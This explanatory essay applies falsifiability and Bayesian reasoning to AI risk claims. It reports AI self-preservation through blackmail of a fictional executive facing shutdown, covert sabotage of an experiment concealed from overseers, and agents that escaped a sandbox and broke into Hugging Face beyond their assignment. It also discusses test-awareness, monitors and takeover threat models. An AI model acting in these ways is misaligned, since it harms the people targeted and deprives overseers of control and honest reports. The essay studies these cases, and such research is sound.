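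Betz thought that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change followed the first rule, and that the rule was unfit for advising governments. An outcome may be missing from the list only because nobody has looked for it. Until July 2026, nobody following this rule would have counted as possible a mass break-in by AI agents that their developer had meant to isolate. People following the second rule would have had it on their list all along, but among countless other things that have never happened. Their list would also include Popper's Latin spell, since no failed performance refutes it. The second rule is safer for someone who wants to know what has not been excluded, but it gives little help in choosing what to prepare for.

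The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined the next step, from what is possible to what people should do. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he used the term "mere possibility argument" for any argument that draws a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have some effect. His examples came from nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices. Opponents argued that nobody should develop it because it could lead to new means of mind control, while supporters argued that somebody should because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries. Hansson noticed that both sides understood the uncertainty of the other's predictions but tended to play down the uncertainty of their own.

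Mere possibility arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good reason to stop, even with no evidence that it is. But Hansson argued that such arguments are far too easy to make. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. A possibility that applies equally to every option gives no reason to prefer one.

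Hansson proposed two tests for warnings about what an action could cause. In the test of alternative effects, people look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and as important. Brain implants could let someone control other people's behavior, but they could also let paralyzed people move again. If the two effects are equally important, they cancel out. If the opposite effect is more important, the argument favors the action. In the test of alternative causes, people ask whether the feared effect is just as plausible without the action. Hansson rejected the complaint that nanotechnology would divide the world into those who have it and those who don't, because any useful new technology could do that.

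Both tests apply easily to AI. "AI could widen the gap between rich and poor" fails the second test unless the speaker can explain why AI would do so more than other inventions. Someone who warns that "criminals could use a published model to design a virus" has to answer the reply that doctors could use it to design a vaccine. They can do this by giving reasons to think the virus is easier to make than the vaccine, and such reasons are evidence about this technology in particular.

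Someone with such evidence can claim more than a mere possibility. In Hansson's example, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him replies that the newspapers say the same of eggs and milk, but he has no reply when he learns that about half of smokers die early from smoking. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011) later set out a five-step procedure that starts with a scientific evaluation of the arguments, followed by the two tests. The last two steps are to assess how serious the remaining possibilities are, for example whether their effects are limited in space and time, and to look for a course of action that people could still defend in hindsight.

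### What one observed failure proves

The most direct way to show that a kind of failure is possible is to observe it. An observed case, called an existence proof, shows that the failure is logically, physically and technically possible for that system under those conditions, and people who know of the case can no longer rule the failure out. The case also refutes any safety claim that covered it.

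Readers can easily read too much into the words "a kind of failure". "There is a black swan" implies "there is a black bird", because a true claim that something exists stays true when a detail is dropped. It does not imply that there is a black swan in Vienna, or a black flamingo, because those claims add or change a detail. Similarly, if a model in a simulated office has blackmailed a fictional manager, then some AI system has attempted blackmail in some setting. This does not logically imply anything about a real office, another model or a worse crime. Inferences about those cases may be reasonable, but they need evidence that the cases are alike.

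### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, researchers at Anthropic published experiments on what they called agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent deliberately harms the organization it works for. They tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for a fictional firm. It could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few ways other than blackmail to prevent the shutdown.

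Under the same prompt, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, some models leaked company secrets or let an executive die when given the opportunity. All the people were fictional, and the researchers knew of no such case in real use.

These results refute the claim that leading models of mid-2025 would never attempt blackmail, since models from five companies did. The percentages describe only the one situation that the researchers built to make blackmail tempting, so no one can infer from the 96% figure how often Claude Opus 4 would have blackmailed anyone in an ordinary office.

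Later work showed how much the behavior depended on the models and their training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for the cause and concluded that most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. They think that where the training gave no guidance, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

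They then tried to train the behavior away. On three staged tests, including the blackmail one, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training on thousands of examples in which the model simply declined a similar temptation lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. But doing well on the staged tests did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail anyone in the test, and Anthropic still regards the problem as unsolved.

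Other researchers also have trouble reproducing the original result with newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethical choices, repeated the blackmail and company-secrets scenarios, and no model did anything harmful in either. Some answers to the blackmail scenario were cut off at the length limit, but the text up to that point was a refusal. A model may refuse in a famous scenario only because it has seen the scenario before, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

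The original finding is still true, because a model behaving well in 2026 doesn't change how another model behaved in 2025. But the claim that "current models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown" was about 2025 models, and anyone who repeats it now needs new evidence.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new evidence about different failures. In one scenario, a model worked as a research assistant at a simulated AI company and had objected unsuccessfully to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized change once in 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though most sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 20 runs without secret interference are still consistent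 with a rate of up to about 14%.

Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for failures and adjusted it against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that a low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario that would have made it fail. They regard 20 runs as enough to show that a behavior recurs, but not to rank the models.

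### The objection from ape language research

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. One of the apes, a chimpanzee named Washoe, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers thought she had coined a name for it. Critics replied that she might just have been naming the water and then the bird. Both sides agreed on which signs she made, but the signs alone were not enough to establish what she meant.

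In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, repeats the mistakes of earlier research on apes. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to other agents, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also runs tests for scheming.

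The objection that evidence is anecdotal is much weaker when the claim is only that a failure can happen. One transcript of a model sending a threatening message is enough to show that it can do so under some conditions. Statistics matter for claims about how often it does so.

The complaint about human traits is harder to answer. "The model sent a message threatening to reveal an affair" describes an output that anyone can read. "The model schemed to preserve itself" adds a motive, and the transcript may fit several motives or none. Kutasov and colleagues favor the explanation that the model is continuing a story, which fits the blackmail transcripts at least as well as a wish to survive does. So the experiments show that a model can blackmail, but not that it can scheme. This seriously limits researchers who want to predict what models will do in new situations, where a model continuing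 a story would behave differently from one trying to survive. It matters less to the person being blackmailed, because a model with a working email account sends real email even if it is only playing a villain.

A model may also respond to signs that it is in a staged test, though the evidence on this is mixed. In one version of the 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. If that pattern held generally, staged tests would make models look safer than they are. But Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not, so the suspicion seems to have made little difference. Lynch and colleagues call these small numbers weak evidence and cannot rule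 out that a model recognized the test without mentioning it.

Cases outside the laboratory do not have this weakness. Lynch and colleagues cite one in which a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used open-source program for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. No researcher had designed the situation, so the case supports the reply to Summerfield and colleagues, although it proves only that an agent can try to damage someone's reputation over rejected code.

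### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The break-in was not staged, and it happened while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another.

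Two reports from August describe what happened. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

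In its technical report, OpenAI stated that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the intrusion a "warning shot".

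This incident is a stronger existence proof than any simulation. It shows that current AI agents can escape an environment that their developer believed was closed, cooperate when their developer meant to keep them apart, and break into another company without a human directing them to. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their assignment, so ignorance of the limits does not explain it. The incident disproves any claim that OpenAI's test environment would contain its agents. Its implications for AI systems far more capable than people are a separate dispute.

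The attack doesn't give a reliable failure rate, because the agents constantly affected one another. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started took part, or a few percent at most, but the rule of three and similar calculations assume independent trials. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. The attack is perhaps better described as one failure with 700 participants, and a single failure is very little evidence of how often failures happen.

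OpenAI considers the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company also reports that, in preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is evidence for a limited claim about OpenAI's products, but the rate would still be above zero, and OpenAI designed the test after the incident.

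The word "outlier" needs qualification because, although the exact combination of events in July may have been rare, OpenAI's own chronology shows that most of its parts had appeared before. Agents were already leaving messages for one another in May, during training, and by late May some had reached the internet without permission. On May 8, an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet made one of the earliest attempts to get around the restrictions. The attempt failed, but it shows that a model may try this even when its task is not hacking. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service, and the staff who responded to an alert decided that the tests could continue.

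The two reports agree about what the agents did but differ somewhat about why. OpenAI says the agents were mainly cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already knew how to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to get through in six days. They warn that it made mistakes and that its assessments of the agents may have been too favorable. The evidence for the break-in does not depend on those assessments, because Hugging Face had already reported it.

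By agreement with OpenAI, METR's investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior had arisen in training. An existence proof cannot answer these questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that independent researchers would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations, search the training data for earlier incidents, and ideally retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappears. OpenAI has since shut down the research model that did most of the damage, and METR's investigators were never able to question it.

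## Risk claims with a date or a condition

"An AI will cause a catastrophe" is an isolated existential claim, so no number of years without a catastrophe could refute it. Someone who calls the warning unfalsifiable is right about this wording. The optimistic claims "an AI will discover a cure for Alzheimer's disease" and "someone will find a way to make AI safe" are unfalsifiable for the same reason. Optimists and pessimists can both reword their claims so that evidence could refute them.

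### Making a warning refutable

Someone making a risk claim could begin by saying how much harm would count. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more. "An AI will kill at least a million people" is clearer about what would prove the claim, since people can count the dead, but without a deadline nothing could refute it. The speaker also has to say when an AI counts as the cause. Cappelen and colleagues expect that after an accident people will be tempted to blame human error rather than the AI system. If a general follows an AI system's bad advice and a million people die, the speaker and those who doubted the claim will probably disagree about the cause unless they agreed on a rule beforehand.

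A risk claim with a date can be proved false. If someone claims that an AI will kill at least a million people by the end of 2035, and 2035 ends without such an event, the claim is false. In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), the philosopher John Watkins, a follower of Popper, used the example of a mermaid to explain why limits matter. If she lives in a certain region, someone who searches all of it is certain to see her, while someone who searches a random tenth of it has a 0.1 probability of seeing her. For a search of the same size, the probability falls as the region grows. If the region is all of space and time, the probability is zero, so a failed search is no evidence that she doesn't exist.

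A deadline limits the search in the same way, and people can check the years up to 2035 by waiting for them to pass. A million deaths would also be hard to miss, unless they were as scattered as the roughly 7 million a year that Cappelen and colleagues attribute to air pollution.

Adding a place, such as India, makes the claim riskier, because a million deaths in Brazil would no longer prove it. Naming the system can let people refute the claim early. If the forecast is about one model and its developer deletes every copy in 2030, nobody has to wait until 2035 to find out whether the forecast was right. A forecast about a named system can be refuted even if it has no date. OpenAI has shut down the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a forecast that this model will go on to cause a catastrophe is already false if no copy survives.

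Each condition added to a forecast of AI failure gives the forecast another way to be wrong. "An AI will kill a million people in India" is false if the deaths happen only in other countries, while "an AI will kill a million people" would still be true. Conditions have the opposite effect on a promise of safety. If a company limits its promise about a chatbot to English conversations on its own website, the promise can be proved wrong in fewer ways.

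The deadline also has to be near enough to be useful. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive the next few thousand years. A forecast about the year 5000 is refutable in principle, but nobody alive today will see the result. According to a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a study of forecasters, the worried and skeptical camps were surprisingly close over a 1,000-year horizon, so much of their disagreement may be about when rather than whether. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asks people to write down refutable predictions of what AI systems will and won't be able to do in a few years, with their confidence in each. A skeptic who writes "no AI will do this by 2029" can be proved wrong, just like an enthusiast who writes that one will.

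If 2035 passes without the predicted failure, that refutes only the dated claim. The speaker can still hold the undated claim and move the date to 2045. Someone who moves the date every ten years is in effect defending the original, undated claim.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The best-known warning about AI has a condition instead of a date. It comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes the thesis. If any group builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The thesis can be written:

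∀x ((Sx ∧ Cx) → Dx)

The thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using techniques and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die because of it. This has the same form as "All swans are white," so if people survived even one superintelligence built this way, the thesis would be false.

The reviewer in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's assurance that they are not exaggerating, and finds such absolute statements a little off-putting. By Popper's standard, the absoluteness is a virtue, because a claim with no exceptions is the easiest to refute.

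But the quoted sentence has no time limit, so it is unclear how long people must live to count as having survived. If everyone is well a year after the first superintelligence is built, a defender can reply that the superintelligence is waiting for a better opportunity, and can give the same reply after fifty years. By contrast, one person alive after ten years would refute the claim that everyone dies within ten years.

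Other terms in the thesis need the same care. If ten years passed without disaster, its defenders might say that the system had not really been a superintelligence, or that its techniques had not been remotely like those of 2025. They could avoid the suspicion that they had changed the definitions afterward by listing in advance the tasks at which a superintelligence must beat the best humans, and by describing which training methods count as current.

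The condition also means that the thesis may be true without being tested. If nobody builds a superintelligence, it is true in the same way that "all swans are white" is true in a world without swans. Although the thesis is about any superintelligence, it is in effect a forecast about the first one that fits the description, because if that one kills everyone, no company is left to build another, and if people survive it, the thesis is false.

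Summaries sometimes soften the claim. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) predicts that the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. A default allows exceptions, so people surviving one superintelligence would not refute this version unless someone had said how many exceptions it allows.

The usual reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that people can build a superintelligence safely. This is an existential claim, because it asserts that at least one safe way to build it exists. Nothing could refute it, since after any failed attempt, another way might still have worked. The warning from Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, is refutable.

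Watkins described a man who searches for a cure for a disease and keeps failing to find one. If the man claims that someone could find a cure with three years of hard research, then three years of hard research without a cure would refute him, but if he claims only that a cure exists, he can go on believing it forever. Watkins added that such stubbornness is sometimes more fruitful for science than giving up. A company that believes safe superintelligence is possible can likewise make its claim testable by naming a method and a date.

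Yudkowsky does not deny that a safe way exists. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he was not claiming that alignment, giving an AI the goals its makers intend, would be impossible for human scientists if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked, but he argues that they will have to succeed on the "first critical try". So "a safe method exists" and "if anyone builds it with today's methods, everyone dies" could both be true. To contradict the second claim, someone would have to argue that AI could be built with methods like today's without everyone dying.

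### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues examine an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise is an existence claim. A single extremely powerful system would prove it, but it could be refuted only if the period it covers ended without one.

The second premise looks like the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares but is harder to refute. One superintelligence that spared everybody would refute their thesis but not the premise, because a later system might still destroy humanity within the following few thousand years.

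If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories. In "technical plateau", the science is too hard for anyone to build an extremely powerful system. In "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. In "alignment", powerful systems exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity. In "oversight", people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity.

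Each story is a universal claim about thousands of years, so, as with a safety claim, one failure would refute it. The technical plateau story is false if anyone builds a system powerful enough to destroy humanity, even if terrorists would have to direct it. Cappelen and colleagues think such a system need not be superintelligent, since millions of human-level AIs controlling weapons and much of the economy could be enough. The cultural plateau story is false if one laboratory defies the ban and builds such a system. As a precedent for an accident ending a technology, Cappelen and colleagues cite airships, which people gave up after the Hindenburg disaster, but they note that none of their precedents has shaped technology for a thousand years.

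The alignment story holds even if an AI is merely indifferent to people. Such an AI could study mathematics or leave for space. But if a system did leave, its makers would go back to work on one they could use, so the story has to hold for later systems too.

Oversight has to work for just as long. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, independent of other years, the chance of getting through 3,000 years without a failure is about 5%. Raising that to 90% would require a failure rate of about one in 28,000 a year. An engineer can accept or reject that figure, but can't check a promise to "keep an eye on it".

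Cappelen and colleagues suggest that stories of survival may be as speculative as stories of destruction. They are right at least that optimism doesn't make a story more testable. Their own terms need a sharper boundary before anyone could test them. They count humanity as destroyed if people lose the ability to control their own destiny, yet they count it as a kind of survival if AI systems rule the earth and leave people to live in something like a wildlife refuge. Observers of that refuge could disagree about which had happened. People living there would, however, clearly refute Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis that everyone dies.

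### Claims that observation can neither prove nor refute

Some claims combine "every" with "some". An example is "for every training method, there is a situation in which it fails":

∀m ∃s F(m, s)

Testers can't prove or refute by observation the claim that every training method produces a system that fails in some situation. If they find a situation in which a system trained by one method fails, the claim may still be false of other methods. If they test a system trained by another method for years without a failure, it may still fail in a situation they haven't tried. The opposite claim, that some training method produces a system that never fails, has the same problem. Proving it would require checking every situation, and refuting it would require finding a failure of every method, including those that nobody has invented.

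Watkins called these "all-and-some" statements. One example, which he took from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that every substance is soluble in some solvent. Dissolving a substance supports the claim, but failing to dissolve one does not refute it, because somebody may later find a solvent that works. Watkins compared such doctrines to the claim that a house is haunted. Strange noises support that claim, but a quiet night does not refute it, because ghosts are often said to be invisible.

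Two claims with the same grammar can differ in how easy they are to test. "Everybody has a mother" is easy to test because a person's mother is whoever they were once joined to by an umbilical cord, so an investigator knows how to look for her. Someone who had started life in a test tube and had never been joined to anybody in this way would refute the claim. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" doesn't specify how to find one, so a lonely person can't refute it by searching and failing.

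Hempel objected that physicists take seriously the hypothesis that every elementary particle has an antiparticle, which is also an all-and-some statement. In *A Rejoinder to Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958), Watkins answered that this hypothesis gives directions for a search. Combined with a description of an experiment, it implied that a machine at Berkeley would record certain events about once every hour.

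Specifying the attackers and a deadline makes the claim about training methods refutable too. "For every training method, ten skilled attackers will find a failure within a month" is a universal claim, so it is false if they find no failure in even one method by the end of the month. The new claim is narrower than the original, because a method might last the month and fail in the second year.

Without a time limit, the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares is an all-and-some statement, meaning that for every superintelligence built with methods like today's, there is some time by which it will have killed everyone. The ten-year limit matters because, without it, a superintelligence that had not yet killed everyone would not refute the thesis.

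Watkins did not think that untestable all-and-some statements were empty. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts the testable hypothesis "gold is insoluble", so a chemist who accepts it will reject that hypothesis and keep looking for a solvent. Böhme's advice to assume that every sufficiently large system has undiscovered flaws has the same form and use. Testing could not refute it, but security engineers who accept it will keep searching for flaws after a test finds none.

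*Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (Watkins, 1958) gives more examples, which Banno (2020) summarizes on a philosophy forum. One is the claim that for every local loss of energy there is a compensating gain elsewhere. Failing to find the gain doesn't refute this claim, because the gain may be somewhere nobody has looked. But the law of conservation of energy is falsifiable when stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine".

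### Tests that come too late

A claim can be falsifiable in principle but impossible to test in time. Everyone's death would falsify the claim "The next model will not kill everyone", but nobody would be left to draw the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis has a related problem, because refuting it requires building the thing they describe as fatal.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes the book's online supplement. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. Researchers can test an AI only Before, but it has to be safe After.

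Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of a co-worker named Bob, whom someone is thinking of making dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that researchers with a good enough theory of how minds work might predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity to take over, but the theory would get its first real test only once an AI had that opportunity.

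An alignment researcher in the same discussion thought that this left out the many stages in between. Developers will build a long series of Bobs, each with more responsibility, from working as an intern to working as a manager and perhaps eventually running a town or a province. For no sign of trouble to appear before the end, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expected failures to appear and grow along the way, so if disaster came, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

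Other participants replied that developers can improve their monitoring after each small failure, but will have only one chance to monitor an AI that really can take over. A capable AI would also have good reason not to reveal itself early. Another participant pointed out that a new environment is not always different in ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

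The main disagreement is over whether an AI's behavior when it cannot win is good evidence of how it would behave when it can. The break-in at Hugging Face gives the researcher some support, because the agents misbehaved long before they were able to do anything worse, and they often acknowledged in writing that they were exceeding their assignment. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that can conceal its reasoning and has a motive to do so. The claim that smaller failures will come first also has a test that would come too late, because only a disaster without warning could refute it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that their theory is functionally unfalsifiable if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

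The table applies these distinctions to eight claims, four of them warnings and four reassurances.

| Claim | Form | What would prove it | What would refute it | Does the test come before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone | Universal, with a condition | Everyone's death, which nobody could observe | People alive after a stated time | No |
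| Cappelen and colleagues, first premise: AI systems will become extremely powerful | Existential, within a few thousand years | One such system | The end of the period without one | Yes, unless the system does harm at once |
| Anthropic's researchers in 2025: a leading model can resort to blackmail in a staged test | Existential | One transcript, which they obtained | Nothing, except a fault in the evidence | Yes |
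| Böhme: every sufficiently large system has undiscovered flaws | All-and-some | Nothing | Nothing | For a single flaw, if defenders find it before attackers do |
| Technical plateau: no AI system will ever become extremely powerful | Universal | Nothing before the period ends | One such system | Yes, unless the system does harm at once |
| Oversight: people will always detect and disable an AI that means to destroy humanity | Universal | Nothing before the period ends | One such AI that they fail to stop | No |
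| The alignment researcher on LessWrong: visible failures will come well before an AI can kill everyone | Universal | Nothing while more powerful systems are still to come | A catastrophe without earlier failures | No |
| Williams and colleagues: no new type of misaligned behavior will reach about 0.003% of the ChatGPT traffic they studied | Bounded, about a rate | A complete and accurate check of that traffic | One new type at that rate | No, but people can act while the harm is small |

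Supporters of oversight could make a claim that can be tested earlier. For instance, they could predict that, before the end of next year, a company's monitors will catch every one of a hundred models that a separate team has trained to sabotage the company's work. A single undetected model would refute the prediction without putting anyone in danger. If all hundred were caught, supporters would still need a reason to think the monitors could catch a much more capable AI.

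## Evidence that counts without refuting

If the monitors caught all hundred saboteurs, most people would trust them more, though the result would not prove that they could catch a much more capable AI. Popper would have said only that the claim had survived a test. Many philosophers and statisticians go further and hold that evidence makes a claim more or less probable. If they are right, evidence can make a claim very improbable even if no observation could refute it.

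### Bayes' rule

The rule for changing a probability in response to evidence takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. Take the probability you gave a hypothesis before the observation, which statisticians call the prior. Multiply it by how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, then divide by how probable the observation was overall, whether or not the hypothesis is true. With H for the hypothesis, E for the observation and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E:

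P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, such as sabotaging its users' work. Any one test has a 30% chance of revealing the tendency if the model has it, and a model without it always passes. The claim that the model has the tendency is existential. It is true if the model would commit sabotage in at least one situation, so passing a test can't refute it.

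Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the tendency. If the developer tests each model once, the test catches 60 of the 200, and the other 140 pass along with the 800 harmless models. Of the 940 models that pass, 140 have the tendency, so one clean test lowers the probability from 20% to about 15%. After ten independent tests, only about six of the 200 would still have a clean record, alongside the 800 harmless models, and the probability falls to about 0.7%. A model that fails even once must be one of the 200, so a single failure raises the probability to 100%.

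"Independent" means that each test has a 30% chance of revealing the tendency, whatever the other tests found. If the developer ran the same test ten times and the model gave the same answer each time, the probability would stay at 15%.

The table shows how the result depends on what the tests can reveal. In the last row, the developer thinks that if the tendency exists, there is a 25% chance that no test would ever reveal it.

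| If the model has the tendency | Before testing | After 1 clean test | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test has a 30% chance of revealing it | 20% | 15% | 0.7% | Practically 0% |
| Each test has a 3% chance of revealing it | 20% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| No test would ever reveal it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One chance in four that no test would reveal it, otherwise 30% per test | 20% | 16% | 6.3% | 5.9% |

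The last row is probably the most realistic for language models, since some of them can recognize a test. The probability falls quickly at first and then levels off at about 5.9%, however many tests the developer adds. The probability of a perfectly hidden tendency rises from 5% to 5.9%, because clean tests count only against tendencies that testing can detect.

One failure can establish that the tendency exists, but clean tests, however many, can only lower the probability that it does. How much a clean test lowers it depends on how likely the test was to reveal the tendency if it existed. If that chance was 99.9%, one clean result would lower the probability from 20% to about 0.025%.

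In line with Duhem's point, the certainty that follows a failure also depends on an assumption, that harmless models never fail. Suppose the judge reading the transcripts wrongly reports sabotage in 5% of tests of harmless models. Then one reported failure raises the probability that a model is dangerous only to 60%, because 60 of the 200 dangerous models would be reported as failing a test and so would 40 of the 800 harmless ones. Rereading the transcript will usually remove most of the doubt.

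Before the test, the developer expects a failure with a probability of 6% and a clean result with a probability of 94%. Under Bayes' rule, the developer's estimate would rise from 20% to 100% after a failure and fall to about 15% after a clean result. Weighted by the chances of each result, these two estimates average out to the original 20%. To be consistent, anyone who would become more worried after a failure must therefore become at least slightly less worried after a clean result.

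Popper rejected this approach to universal laws. He argued that in an infinite universe a strictly universal law has a probability of zero no matter what anyone observes, and Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. His argument is weaker against a claim about one AI system, which people will use a limited number of times.

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a different warning in *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation* (2015). He was responding to an article about a meeting of philosophers and physicists, which described trust in a theory as sliding between 0 and 100 percent as information comes in. Gelman objected that in the most successful Bayesian statistics, statisticians instead build a model, derive what the data should look like, and check the model against the data, which is much closer to Popper's approach.

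Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the developer lists. If the developer lists "no tendency" and "a tendency that each test has a 30% chance of revealing", but the model in fact has a hidden trigger, ten clean tests will still lower the calculated probability of the listed tendency to 0.7%. The developer can't tell from this calculation that the true explanation was missing from the list.

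### When finding nothing is evidence

Bayes' rule shows that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a popular saying in arguments about risk, is false as a general rule. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that in probability theory absence of evidence "is always evidence of absence", provided that finding the evidence would have raised the probability of the claim. He added that it may be very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to leave the sign that people looked for.

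A fossil with features between those of two living species is evidence that the species share an ancestor. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), considers whether failing to find such a fossil is evidence against a shared ancestor. Sober compared how probable the failure is if the species share an ancestor with how probable it is if they don't. An observation favors whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

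Suppose a search would find such a fossil one time in a hundred if the species share an ancestor, and never if they don't. The probability of finding nothing is then 99% if they share an ancestor and 100% if they don't. This result does favor separate ancestry, but so slightly that biologists can ignore it. The saying is a reasonable warning here, because fossils rarely form and a search is likely to find nothing either way.

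How strongly a red team's clean report counts against a flaw depends on how likely the team was to find that flaw if it existed. If a skilled team spends three months looking for a way past a chatbot's safeguards and finds none, that is evidence against an easy one, because the team would probably have found it. It is much weaker evidence against a trigger phrase of twenty random words, which the team would almost certainly have missed.

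Sober also discussed a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches fish with a net and finds that every one is longer than ten inches, but the net cannot hold anything shorter. Every fish caught would be that long whether or not the lake had smaller ones, so the catch is not evidence for either possibility. Likewise, if a company deletes every conversation that its filter flags and then searches the rest for dangerous answers, finding few of them doesn't show that the model rarely gives them.

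### Severe tests

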